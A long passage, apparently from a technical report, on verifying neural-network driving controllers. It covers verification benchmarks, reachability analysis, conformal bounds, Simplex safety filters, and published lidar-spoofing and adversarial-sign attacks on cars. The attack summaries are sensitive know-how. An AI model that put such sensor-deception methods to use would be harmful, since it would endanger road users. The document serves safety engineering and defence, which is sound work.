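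The benchmarks include image classifiers, malware detectors, power-grid models and aircraft controllers. Their networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. A network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify, because the number of splits depends on how many neurons can change sign within the input set. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, an image classifier, some of which allowed changes to only one pixel. Yet no tool proved any of the 45 properties of three traffic-sign classifiers with at most 1.8 million parameters. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, and the other nine remain open.

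The most encouraging result for the cruise controller comes from ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that tell aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the other aircraft's relative position. When researchers first checked properties of these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds each. Verifying a controller with four inputs and a similar number of neurons should therefore be feasible.

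### Errors in the verifiers

A safety case that relies on a verifier also relies on the verifier's code. Most of the incorrect results in 2026 came from Agate, an unfinished tool that produced 955. Its author attributed them to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results, 86 of them on a single benchmark of sentence classifiers. α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. The count also includes missing counterexamples, so an incorrect result is not always a false proof.

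False proofs may also have gone unnoticed. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they can penalise a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the next best tool proved 123. This could be a real advance, but ACT had ten incorrect results elsewhere, and the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images with easy counterexamples, so little could have exposed a mistake. Another tool, SobolBox, reports that a property holds after sampling many inputs and optimising from the most promising ones. Its author states that such answers are not proofs, but they earned full marks on several benchmarks.

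A better safeguard would be to require each tool to output a proof that a small, separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues list this as a longer-term goal. It would also help with Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. Vibecheck had no incorrect results in the main track, but that is weaker evidence than a checkable proof.

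Rounding can also make tools disagree, in a subtler way. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round every number. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that satisfied the constraints within a fixed tolerance, which can change the answer. In the small network above, the property $y \le 2.0001$ is true. The input (1.0001, 0) gives $y = 2.0002$ but lies 0.0001 outside the allowed set. With a tolerance of 0.0001, it would count as a counterexample, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right.

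Since 2026, a counterexample input has to lie exactly in the allowed set. The organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment, and if the output breaks the property exactly, any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the input gets full points and no other tool is penalised. The competition's secondary track included 50 properties of an adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of them, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported counterexamples to 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, the tools must have contradicted each other on at least one property. The tolerance rule may explain why none of them lost points.

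For a car, the relevant rounding is done by its own processor, which often runs a compressed version of the network. A proof about the original network does not automatically hold for the compressed one.

### Local robustness and its limits

Many of the image benchmarks concern local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an image $x_0$ with correct label $c$ if no small change to the pixels alters the label:

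$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } \max_i |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon, \quad f(x) = c$$

With $\varepsilon = 2/255$, each colour value of each pixel may change by up to two of its 255 brightness steps, independently of the others. Interest in this property grew out of adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered almost invisibly to make a network misclassify them.

Even this limited property is hard to prove. For VNN-COMP, Konstantin Kaulen trained networks to make verification more likely to succeed. One of them classified 83.5% of small photographs in a standard test set correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove the classification both correct and robust for only 66.0% of them at $\varepsilon = 2/255$. For a network of the same design trained for $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, 5% of verification attempts were unfinished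 after 1,000 seconds.

Local robustness also leaves out most of what matters to a driver. It covers only the neighbourhoods of the chosen test images, and an image from a future drive will almost certainly lie outside them. Fog or a low sun can change thousands of pixels by far more than 8/255, so the property does not cover such changes either. It does cover a huge number of speckled images that no camera would produce. Even a stable label in one frame does not imply that the car will brake in time.

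Properties of controllers are more useful because their inputs are physical quantities. For the cruise controller, the set $X$ is a range of gaps and speeds, not just values close to those recorded at one moment, and a few such sets can cover all the conditions in which the controller operates.

### Following the loop through time

Whether the gap stays above 5 metres depends on how the controller and the car respond to each other over time, so a proof that the controller brakes firmly at short range is not enough. Reachability analysis follows the whole loop. It starts from a set of possible states, such as all gaps from 79 to 100 metres, and computes a set containing every acceleration the controller could command from there. It then applies the equations of motion to get a set containing every possible next state, and repeats both steps until the end of the period. If none of these sets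 contains an unsafe state, the model is safe for that period.

Each set is an over-approximation, so it may contain states the car can never reach. The next step starts from the enlarged set, so the excess can accumulate. For example, a controller might change the gap $d$ by $u = -0.5\,(d-50)$ at each step, which halves any deviation from 50 metres. If $d$ lies between 40 and 60, the true next gap lies between 45 and 55. A tool that treats $d$ and $u$ as unrelated computes that $u$ lies between −5 and 5, adds this to the range from 40 to 60, and gets a gap between 35 and 65. The computed range grows by half at each step and is 152 metres wide after five steps, when the true range is 0.6 metres wide.

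The remedy is to track how $u$ depends on $d$. Many tools do this with Taylor models, which describe each quantity as a polynomial in the starting values plus a small interval for the error. In the example, the polynomial for the next gap is $0.5d+25$, which gives the correct range. A neural network is not a polynomial, so tools first enclose its output between linear bounds, as in the hand calculation. If the sets still grow too fast, the tool can split the starting set and follow each piece separately.

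### The cruise control benchmark

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compares tools for this kind of analysis on twelve benchmarks, including an adaptive cruise control. Its controller is a network with five layers of 20 neurons that receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance and the relative speed. It updates its acceleration command every 0.1 seconds.

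At the start, the gap is between 79 and 100 metres, the rear car drives at 30.0 to 30.2 m/s and the lead car at 32.0 to 32.2 m/s. The lead car then brakes with a command of −2 m/s². For the next five seconds, the distance must satisfy

$$D_{rel} \ge 10 + 1.4\, v_{ego}$$

where $v_{ego}$ is the speed of the rear car in m/s. At 30 m/s the required gap is 52 metres. All four tools verified this property.

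| Tool | Result on cruise control | Time | Difficulties elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| immrax | Verified, for a controller that acts continuously | 0.120 s | Results for only five of the twelve benchmarks |
| JuliaReach | Verified | 0.492 s | No answer on a quadrotor, on spacecraft docking, or on one of two robot navigation controllers |
| CROWN-Reach | Verified | 2.920 s | No answer on CartPole, a pole balanced on a moving cart |
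| CORA | Verified | 3.176 s | No answer on spacecraft docking or on one of two double pendulum controllers |

However, this is an easy test for a cruise controller. A rough calculation from the benchmark's equations shows that a car that ignored the lead car and held 30.2 m/s would still be about 67 metres behind it after five seconds, well above the required 52. The lead car also brakes far more gently than it would in an emergency. The result shows that the tools can follow a small network through 50 control steps in a few seconds, but it is weak evidence that the controller works well.

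The other benchmarks show the methods' limits. CartPole has only four state variables, but the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the over-approximation can grow over 500 steps. CORA succeeded on it only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set. For the quadrotor, which has twelve state variables, JuliaReach could prove the property only from starting ranges 100 times narrower than required. CROWN-Reach proved it for the full ranges in 58 minutes by dividing them into 1,024 pieces, whereas CORA took 33 seconds. No tool solved the docking problem, whose safety limit is a nonlinear function of position and speed.

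A controller may be safe even when a tool fails to verify it. In the docking task, for example, CORA's simulations all looked stable while the computed sets grew without limit. An unknown result is still not much use to the manufacturer, because it leaves the safety case without a proof.

The immrax result also applies to a slightly different system, because the tool assumes that the controller reacts continuously, whereas the benchmark controller holds each command until the next update. This difference reversed the verdict on a single pendulum. The other three tools verified the controller with updates every 0.05 seconds, while immrax found a violation with continuous control. A proof about the cruise controller therefore needs to use the actual car's update timing.

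The training method can make a controller easier to verify. The robot navigation benchmark has two controllers, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other trained on sets of states instead of single points. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. JuliaReach, another verification tool, could verify only the set-trained controller.

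Progress on these problems has been slow. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) used the same twelve benchmarks in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, and the four returning tools reached essentially the same verdicts as before. The main improvement was in speed. For example, JuliaReach cut its time on one double pendulum controller from 40 minutes to 14. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons, far fewer than the largest networks that tools can verify in isolation.

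### From five seconds to a whole drive

A longer horizon requires more steps and produces looser sets, so reachability analysis alone cannot cover an hour on the motorway. Engineers can instead look for an invariant, a set of states that the car never leaves once it is inside. They must prove that every state in the set is safe and that every step from a state in the set keeps the car in the set. A car that starts in the set then stays safe indefinitely.

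Neither fact requires following the car for more than one step, so an ordinary network verification tool can check both. Engineers build one large network from the controller, the equations of motion and a second network that describes the set. VNN-COMP 2026 included twelve such instances, from control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all twelve, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. An invariant of this kind for the cruise controller would be far more useful than a five-second guarantee. The same sets are useful for safety filters, which override the controller at run time.

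It is hard to find a set of states that excludes every unsafe state but still includes ordinary driving. If the lead car can brake at 8 m/s² and the rear car at only 6 m/s², the set must exclude many of the gaps that people leave every day.

### When the input is a camera image

So far the controller has received the distance as a number. In many cars, a network computes that number from a camera image, and the proof must then cover a set of images. For the cruise controller, this set would contain every view of a car 30 metres ahead, in any weather and light, on any road. Nobody can write this set down as limits on pixel values. Limits wide enough to include all these views would also admit pictures of an empty road, and tightening them to exclude other scenes would also exclude most real views of the car.

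One response is to train a model of the world that produces the images. In a VNN-COMP benchmark by Feiyang Cai, Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak, a generator network takes a distance and four numbers that represent the surroundings, and outputs an image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. Joined together, the two form a network with five inputs, so the pixels become an internal layer and the input set is again a small box. The property to verify is that the estimated distance stays close to the distance given to the generator.

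The best tools settled 20 of the 21 instances, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. The images were at most 64 by 64 pixels. A counterexample here is hard to interpret, because the estimator may have been wrong about an accurate image or the generator may have placed the vehicle at the wrong distance.

A related benchmark joins a generator to a controller that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. Its four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings. Each property states that the controller's output stays within a fixed margin of a simple linear formula over a small region. Nine tools settled all 60 instances, and 59 of the properties held. Engineers can then use the formulas and margins in place of the network when they analyse the closed loop.

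These proofs also assume that the generator can produce a close enough match for every image the real camera will record. Nobody can prove this, for the same reason that nobody can write down the set of images. A generator trained on dry roads may have no setting that produces spray behind a lorry, in which case the proof would not cover spray. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) doubt that such models can stand in for the real environment, and add that verifying them in a closed loop is still difficult to scale.

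### Measuring the perception error instead

Geng and colleagues treat the perception network's output as the true value plus an error, which avoids modelling the images. They find a limit on the error using conformal prediction, a statistical method that works for any distribution of errors, and give that limit to a reachability tool.

Suppose that engineers record 99 drives with an accurate reference sensor and note the largest distance error in each. They sort these 99 numbers. If a new drive comes from the same distribution, its largest error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 drives. The probability that it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the recorded errors is therefore at least 95%. In general, with $N$ drives and an accepted failure probability $\alpha$, the limit is

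$$\eta = \text{the } \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil\text{-th smallest of the } N \text{ recorded errors}$$

If $\eta$ is 1.8 metres, it satisfies the cruise controller's assumption that every distance reading is within 2 metres of the true distance. The guarantee applies to whole drives rather than single readings, so it also avoids the earlier problem of a sensor that is right 99.9% of the time but still wrong 36 times an hour.

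A single limit for the whole drive is often too cautious. A camera may judge distance well at 20 metres and badly at 100, and one bad reading at long range would inflate the limit everywhere. Geng and colleagues divide the possible states into regions and compute a separate limit $\eta_i$ for each, using the largest error of each drive while the car was in that region. The accepted failure probabilities of the regions add up to the total:

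$$\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \dots + \alpha_M = \alpha$$

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the error then stays within its limit in every region throughout the drive. In that case, the reachable sets contain every state the car passes through, so the drive is safe if these sets are safe.

A search algorithm chooses the regions and their probabilities. It gives most weight to states that the system visits often and to the first moments of a drive, when an error has the most time to grow. The regions add computation, because a reachable set that crosses a boundary splits into two branches with different limits. Geng and colleagues merge these branches when they overlap, which makes the sets somewhat larger but keeps the analysis feasible.

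They tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem, with an image-based perception network, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car that senses its surroundings with laser ranging. In both cases the reachable sets were significantly smaller than those from an earlier method whose limits varied with time instead of state. The racing car used a conventional controller, so only its perception was learned.

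The method assumes that the equations of motion are correct and that new drives use the same controller and come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The controller matters because a new one takes the car into different situations, such as shorter gaps, where the camera may be less accurate. In the example fleet, the distress estimator changes every night and influences how the car drives, so limits from last month's drives may no longer hold. The limits also do not cover attacks.

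Also, the limit is finite only if $N+1 \ge 1/\alpha$, so 99 drives cannot support a failure probability below 1%. Supporting a probability of $10^{-7}$ per one-hour drive, which would match the figure in the EU's 2022 regulation, would take about ten million recorded hours. The 95% in the example is an average over the sets of drives that could have been recorded, and the figure for a particular set may be lower. This makes the guarantee weaker than the nested form that Li and colleagues recommend.

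### Using the geometry of the scene

Certified pose estimation calculates a camera's position and orientation relative to an object, called its pose, and gives a limit on the error of the result. If the object's shape is known, the pose can be determined geometrically from where the object's features appear in the image.

For the cruise control, the features could be the tail lights of the car ahead. If the lights are $W$ metres apart, the camera's focal length is $F$ pixels and the lights appear $w$ pixels apart, the distance is

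$$d = \frac{F\,W}{w}$$

With $F = 1000$ and $W = 1.5$, lights 50 pixels apart mean a distance of 30 metres. If a verification tool has proved that the network locates each light to within one pixel, the spacing is between 48 and 52 pixels and the distance is between 28.8 and 31.3 metres. At 100 metres the lights are only 15 pixels apart, and the same error allows any distance from 88 to 115 metres. Engineers can use these limits, which involve no probability, directly in a reachability analysis.

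Another assumption is that the geometric model is right. If the car ahead is narrow, with lights 1.3 metres apart, the formula gives a distance of 34.6 metres when the true distance is 30, and the controller leaves too little room. Geng and colleagues object more broadly that explicit physical models of sensors are tractable but cannot capture the randomness of real sensing, such as reflected laser beams. For tail lights, the equivalent would be a reflection on a wet road that the network mistakes for a lamp.

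The one-pixel proof itself also needs a set of images, and current tools can handle only small sets. The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP illustrates the scale, although it concerns image classifiers for indoor robots, not pose estimation. It uses a dense three-dimensional map of each room to compute how every pixel changes as the camera moves. Three tools settled 99 of the 100 instances and proved 93 of the properties, but only for camera movements on the order of 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A car at 120 km/h travels 0.01 millimetres in 0.3 microseconds, so a proof for one second of driving would need about three million such steps, even in a scene where nothing else moves.

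## Safety checks at run time, and deceived sensors

Engineers who cannot prove in advance that a network behaves well can still check each of its commands while the car drives. They can do this with a safety filter, a simple, verifiable program that overrides any unsafe command.

### The Simplex architecture

Most safety filters follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its parts. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally drives the machine but comes with no guarantee. A much simpler safe controller may do little more than stop the machine. A monitor tracks the machine's state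 and switches between the two controllers using a rule that engineers write for each system.

Sorting a list shows why this can work. Suppose a fast but unproven program sorts the list, and a few lines of code check that the result is in order and contains the same items as the original. If the check fails or the program takes too long, a slow, proven program sorts the list instead. The final result is always correct, even when the fast program makes mistakes.

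A car cannot redo an acceleration in this way. The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still recover, so engineers need to know which states are recoverable. For simple systems, they can use a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that keeps falling under the safe controller. Nesti and colleagues note that the region it gives always lies inside the true recoverable region, so any error is on the cautious side. Reachability analysis can also run on board, but it may need more memory and processing power than the machine has. For a small rover whose surroundings were too varied to describe with equations, Nesti and colleagues limited its speed and its distance to obstacles. They tested the architecture on this rover and on an inverted pendulum, and report that the fallback prevented faults caused by the learning component.

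The safety argument for any such design has four premises:

1. The safe set is right, meaning that the safe controller can keep the machine safe from every state in it.
2. The monitor knows the current state.
3. The switch happens before the machine leaves the safe set.
4. The safe controller works when the monitor calls on it.

None of these premises involves the learned controller, so the manufacturer in the example can retrain the distress estimator every night without repeating the proof, which is the design's main advantage.

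*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) notes that a provably safe fallback controller can be difficult to build. It proposes a variant of Simplex that does not require one and relies more on checks at run time. In a car, this could mean checking at every step that the fallback controller's plan for the next few seconds ends in a safe stop.

### Shields and barrier functions

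Handing the car to another controller is abrupt, and switching rapidly between two controllers can make a system unstable. A shield instead keeps the learned controller running and blocks only its unsafe actions. In the classic version, engineers describe the system as a finite set of states and actions and write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen. They then compute which actions in each state allow the requirement to hold from then on. For TEACHING's demonstrator, which chose among three driving profiles, a shield could remove the aggressive profile whenever the gap is short.

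A control barrier function does something similar when states and commands are continuous. It is a function $h$ of the state $x$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter allows a command $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, $h$ may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge not at all. The filter passes on the allowed command that is closest to the one the learned controller chose.

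For the cruise controller, engineers might try $h = d - 1.3\,v$, where $d$ is the gap and $v$ the car's speed, so that the car stays at least 1.3 seconds behind the one ahead. The condition then limits the acceleration $a$:

$$a \le \frac{v_{lead} - v + \gamma h}{1.3}$$

With both cars at 30 m/s and $\gamma = 0.5$ per second, the acceleration limit is 2.3 m/s² at a gap of 45 metres, 0.4 m/s² at 40 metres and zero at 39 metres. The occupant would feel the acceleration fade without noticing a switch.

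The difficult part is guaranteeing that an allowed command always exists, which this $h$ does not do. If the lead car has slowed to 20 m/s when $h$ reaches zero, the rule requires braking at 7.7 m/s², but the brakes may deliver only 6 m/s². A usable barrier function has to account for the braking distances of both cars.

### A filter for the cruise controller

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that researchers at the company Mobileye published in 2017, includes a formula for the minimum gap that does this. It assumes that the lead car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. During a response time $\rho$, the rear car may still accelerate at up to $a$. After that it brakes at $b$ or harder, while the lead car brakes at no more than $b_{lead}$. The minimum gap is the difference between the two stopping distances, or zero if the difference is negative:

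$$d_{min} = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_{lead}^2}{2b_{lead}}$$

With both cars at 30 m/s, a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 6 m/s² and lead braking of 8 m/s², this gives

$$d_{min} = 15 + 0.25 + 80.1 - 56.3 \approx 39 \text{ metres}$$

The filter recalculates $d_{min}$ many times a second. If the measured gap is at least $d_{min}$, the filter passes on the learned controller's command. Otherwise it brakes at 6 m/s². To avoid rapid switching, it might hand control back only once the gap is 6 metres above the minimum. In the worst case the cars stop bumper to bumper, so a manufacturer that wants them to stop 5 metres apart must add 5 metres to the threshold. The figures below don't include this margin.

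The controller still has a wide range for personalisation above 39 metres. It could follow at 45 metres when the distress score is low and at 75 metres when it is high. It could also begin to slow earlier and more gently for a tense occupant. The score cannot change the threshold or soften the emergency braking. The system will not follow at 30 metres, one second behind the car ahead, even if the driver prefers that distance. The override is likely to distress the occupant, which is another reason to keep the following distance well above the limit.

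The safe set depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If worn tyres reduce the car's own braking from 6 to 5 m/s², the minimum gap rises from 39 to 55 metres. Another car may also cut in 20 metres ahead, which puts the state outside the safe set even if the controller has made no mistake. The filter can then only brake, and the cars may still collide if the other driver brakes too. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the driver who cut in would be to blame for such a collision.

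Response time matters about as much. It has to cover sensing, computation and the build-up of brake pressure, and doubling it to one second raises the minimum gap to 60 metres. Nesti and colleagues point out that the software and hardware that run neural networks are built for good average speed, so their delays vary widely. Their design therefore keeps the monitor and the safe controller in an isolated part of the computer with its own real-time operating system, and can switch to the safe controller when the network misses a deadline.

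The fallback is relatively easy to choose for a cruise controller, because braking in a straight line is usually safe. What the safe controller should do is much less obvious for a drone over a crowd or a car in a tunnel.

### When the filter has the wrong distance

Suppose the true gap is 36 metres and the sensor reports 40. The filter, working as designed, compares 40 with the 39 metres required and lets the learned controller carry on, although the state is already unsafe. If the lead car now brakes at its limit and the rest of the formula's worst case also occurs, the rear car is 3 metres short of the room it needs and hits the lead car at about 22 km/h.

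Errors in speed can be worse. If the lead car is driving at 28 m/s and the sensor reports 30 m/s, the filter still uses a minimum gap of 39 metres, when the true minimum is 46 metres.

*Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) lists estimation error and sensor noise among the most common sources of uncertainty in control. In the 186 studies it surveys, run-time monitoring is one of the main responses to uncertainty. But a monitor usually reads the same sensors as the controller it supervises, so bad sensor data can give both the same wrong estimate of the system's state.

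A safety margin is enough when the sensor's error is limited. If the reported distance is never more than 2 metres too high, a threshold of 41 metres ensures that the true gap is at least 39 metres. Conformal prediction can supply such a margin for ordinary conditions, but not for an attacker, who may make the error as large as the sensor allows or hide the car ahead from the sensor.

### Lidar attacks on moving vehicles

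A lidar measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their reflections. As *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains, an attacker's laser signal arrives through the same physical channel as real reflections, so the sensor accepts it as legitimate. The attacker can add fake objects to the sensor's data or remove real ones.

Until recently, researchers had shown this mostly indoors or at walking pace. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested it from the roadside against a car approaching at up to 60 km/h, trying to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*). With one recent lidar, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time at every distance down to 20 metres. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time at 20 to 30 metres. By the formula above,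 a car at 60 km/h needs about 35 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle, so a filter that first detects the pedestrian at 20 metres cannot stop the car in time.

Another lidar had pulse fingerprinting, a feature that helps it recognise its own pulses. At 60 km/h, an attack adapted to this feature succeeded every time beyond 40 metres and 50% of the time at 20 to 30 metres. However, the detector found the pedestrian at 20 to 30 metres only 49% of the time without an attack, so the 50% success rate is weak evidence that the attack had any effect at that range.

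Sato and colleagues also attacked a small test vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. Under attack, it hit the inflatable car at about 5 km/h. In another test, it stopped for a wall that did not exist and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. The evidence that the attacks work at high speed and the evidence that they work on a self-driving vehicle therefore come from separate experiments. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that commercial robotaxis may have countermeasures.

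Many cars also use lidar to locate themselves on a map. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) produced position errors of more than 4.2 metres in experiments on ground vehicles, with all three localisation algorithms tested. Such an error is larger than the width of a typical lane, so a car could measure the gap to a vehicle in the wrong lane.

### Altered signs and commercial cameras

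The best-known attacks on cameras use stickers or posters that make a network misread a traffic sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier, and reported that its signs consistently fooled the system in real driving conditions. It was unclear how far this result applied to other cars.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a camera. Because the cars' software is secret, they designed each attack on two freely available networks. They tested 30 combinations of attack, network, car and type of sign, with three runs each, and only two combinations (6.67%) worked. The original papers had reported an average success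 rate of 51.6% on networks other than the ones used to design the attacks.

Both successful attacks fooled the stop-sign function of the same car, and each worked in all three runs. That car recognised every altered speed-limit sign. Laboratory results poorly predicted which attack would work. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed against every car, while one with a published rate of 18.9% fooled the vulnerable car every time.

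Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason for the failures. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past it, even if the sign was visible for only one second and then gone for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the camera could detect the sign. With an independent 90% chance at each of ten moments, it succeeds on only 35% of approaches. Memory also makes it easier to fake a sign, because the fake has to be detected only once. With an independent 10% chance at each of ten moments, a fake sign is detected on 65% of approaches.

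But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the car that was fooled had this kind of memory and the one car without it resisted all six attacks.

The results do not show that most commercial cars are safe from altered signs. An attack that failed in all three runs could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The cars drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. The attacks came from papers published between 2018 and 2022, and an attacker may have better ones now.

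### Comparing several sensors

Most of these experiments target one sensor, but cars often combine several. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, found that researchers had evaluated only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system that fuses sensors. Success rates from the other 55 probably overstate the danger to cars that use sensor fusion.

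The benefit of fusion depends on how the car combines the readings. Suppose each sensor is accurate to within 2 metres when it is not under attack. Two such sensors can differ by up to 4 metres, so an alarm sounds only when the difference is larger. If the true gap is 36 metres, the camera reads 38 and an attacker makes the lidar read 42, the alarm does not sound. The average is 40 metres, which is 4 metres too high, and the filter's margin covers only 2.

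If the filter uses the smaller reading instead, it gets 38. As long as at least one sensor is uncompromised, the smaller reading is at most 2 metres too high, and a threshold of 41 metres is enough. However, a ghost object in either sensor now makes the car brake. With three sensors, the filter can protect against both hidden cars and ghost objects by using the middle reading, which is within 2 metres of the true gap even if an attacker completely controls one sensor.

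This guarantee requires that an attacker cannot deceive two sensors at once. The survey by Zhang and colleagues includes an attack in which a single physical object went undetected by both camera and lidar. Extra lidars may not add much protection either. Sato and colleagues point out that lidars interfere with each other when they scan the same area, so probably only one lidar covers each area. Many perception systems also fuse sensors with a learned network, for which no simple bound like the one above holds. In one attack in the survey, false lidar data alone dominated the fused result.

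### Consistency checks and unfamiliar inputs

A consistency check tests a reading against the laws of physics or earlier readings. If the measured gap jumps from 36 to 90 metres in a tenth of a second, the lead car would have to be pulling away at 540 m/s, so the filter can reject the reading. But if the reported gap drifts upward by 10 centimetres per reading, the lead car only appears to be driving 1 m/s faster, and after four seconds the error is 4 metres. Zhang and colleagues explain that such checks work because many attacks are imprecise or hard to keep up from one frame to the next. The checks are much less useful against an attacker who can alter readings precisely and keep doing so across frames.

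Other cars can provide an independent view. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, compare a car's lidar scan with scans from nearby cars, assuming that an attacker can typically deceive only one vehicle at a time. The example fleet could do this only where its cars drive close together, and each car would have to trust data from unfamiliar cars.

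Out-of-distribution detectors look for images unlike those in the training data. They compute a score for each image, for example from the network's uncertainty or from the distance between the image's internal representation and those of the training images. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor stops relying on the network. However, the network's output for an unfamiliar image is not necessarily wrong. A network may correctly measure the distance to a pink lorry it has never seen, yet misjudge the distance to an ordinary grey car.

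The detector's threshold determines its rate of false alarms. Researchers commonly report how many unfamiliar images get through when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones. At ten images a second, rejecting the other 5% would cause 1,800 false alarms an hour, and rejecting even 0.1% would cause 36.

The filter could wait for five alarms in a row, which removes most isolated errors. But the wait takes half a second, and if that raises the response time from 0.5 to 1 second, the minimum gap rises from 39 to 60 metres. Waiting also would not remove the long runs of alarms that rain or spray can trigger.

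Attacks are rare, so alarms are hard to interpret. If a car is attacked once in a million hours and has a false alarm once in a thousand hours, there are about a thousand false alarms for every real attack. Emergency braking at every alarm would probably cause more collisions than it prevented, since the car behind may be following too closely. A better response to a doubtful alarm is to slow down gradually. Sato and colleagues also suggest slowing down, but consider the right recovery an open problem that depends heavily on the situation. They expect the lidar attack that hides objects to be easy to detect, because it leaves a distinctive random pattern in the scan, but they did not test a detector.

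### Vision-language models behind a filter

Some developers now want to use vision-language models, which are large networks that take in images and text and can describe a scene or suggest a plan. These models could recognise that the lorry ahead has a loose load, a situation few engineers would think to write a rule for. They typically have billions of parameters, far more than the networks that current tools can verify.

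A model's size is only one obstacle to verifying it. Zheng and colleagues argue that for many open-ended tasks it is difficult even to state what a correct model would do, so there is nothing definite to prove. They propose leaving the model unverified and limiting its authority. The model helps turn camera images into an explicit list of objects, positions and relations, called a symbolic world model, and may also help with planning. A monitor checks the list and the proposed action against written safety conditions. A shield blocks or changes any single action that would break a condition. If the assumptions behind the whole plan fail, a verified safe controller takes over.

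This works best when the model's advice adds caution. If it recommends staying 80 metres behind the lorry with the loose load, the cruise filter can accept this without knowing whether the load is loose, because 80 metres is above the minimum. But if the model advises ignoring an object because it is only a plastic bag, accepting the advice means relaxing a safety condition based on an unverified model's output. No simple program can check whether the object is a bag.

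Zheng and colleagues admit that the world model may be wrong. If the network leaves a pedestrian off the list, the later reasoning can be formally correct but rest on a false model of the world. This is the same weakness as the 40-metre reading, and it may be worse here because a missing object gives engineers no number to add a margin to. Zheng and colleagues propose that each item on the list carry its uncertainty and a record of the evidence for it, but keeping this information meaningful from the camera to the brakes is still a research problem.

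The monitor also has limits. It cannot check some properties because they depend on the future or on physical conditions that no sensor measures, and others take too long to check while the car is moving. Engineers have to set many thresholds by testing, such as the level of uncertainty at which the safe controller takes over, and Zheng and colleagues stress that these thresholds are evidence, not guarantees. Even "maintain a safe distance" has no exact meaning until someone specifies the conditions. The formula for the minimum gap does this by assuming four numbers.

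Zheng and colleagues report no experiments of their own, so it is unknown how often their design would miss a danger or intervene unnecessarily. They call for benchmarks that measure how well monitors work and whether the system stays safe when they intervene. They also suggest that an updated model should need only limited re-checking if it still meets the same contract with the other components, but there are no rules yet for deciding when earlier evidence still applies.

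## Keeping a proven model correct on an embedded device

The proofs described so far are about a network with fixed weights, and most assume exact arithmetic. The car runs a program on a chip, and that program can differ from the network in the proof. The chip may use less precise numbers, a hardware fault may change a stored weight, or other programs may delay the result. The network may also keep learning after the proof, and someone may tamper with it. The safety filter is software too, so all of these problems except continued learning also apply to it.

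### Coarser numbers

Networks usually train with 32-bit floating-point numbers. To save memory and power, engineers often convert the finished network to small integers, a step called quantisation. With 8 bits, each weight $w$ becomes a whole number of steps of size $s$:

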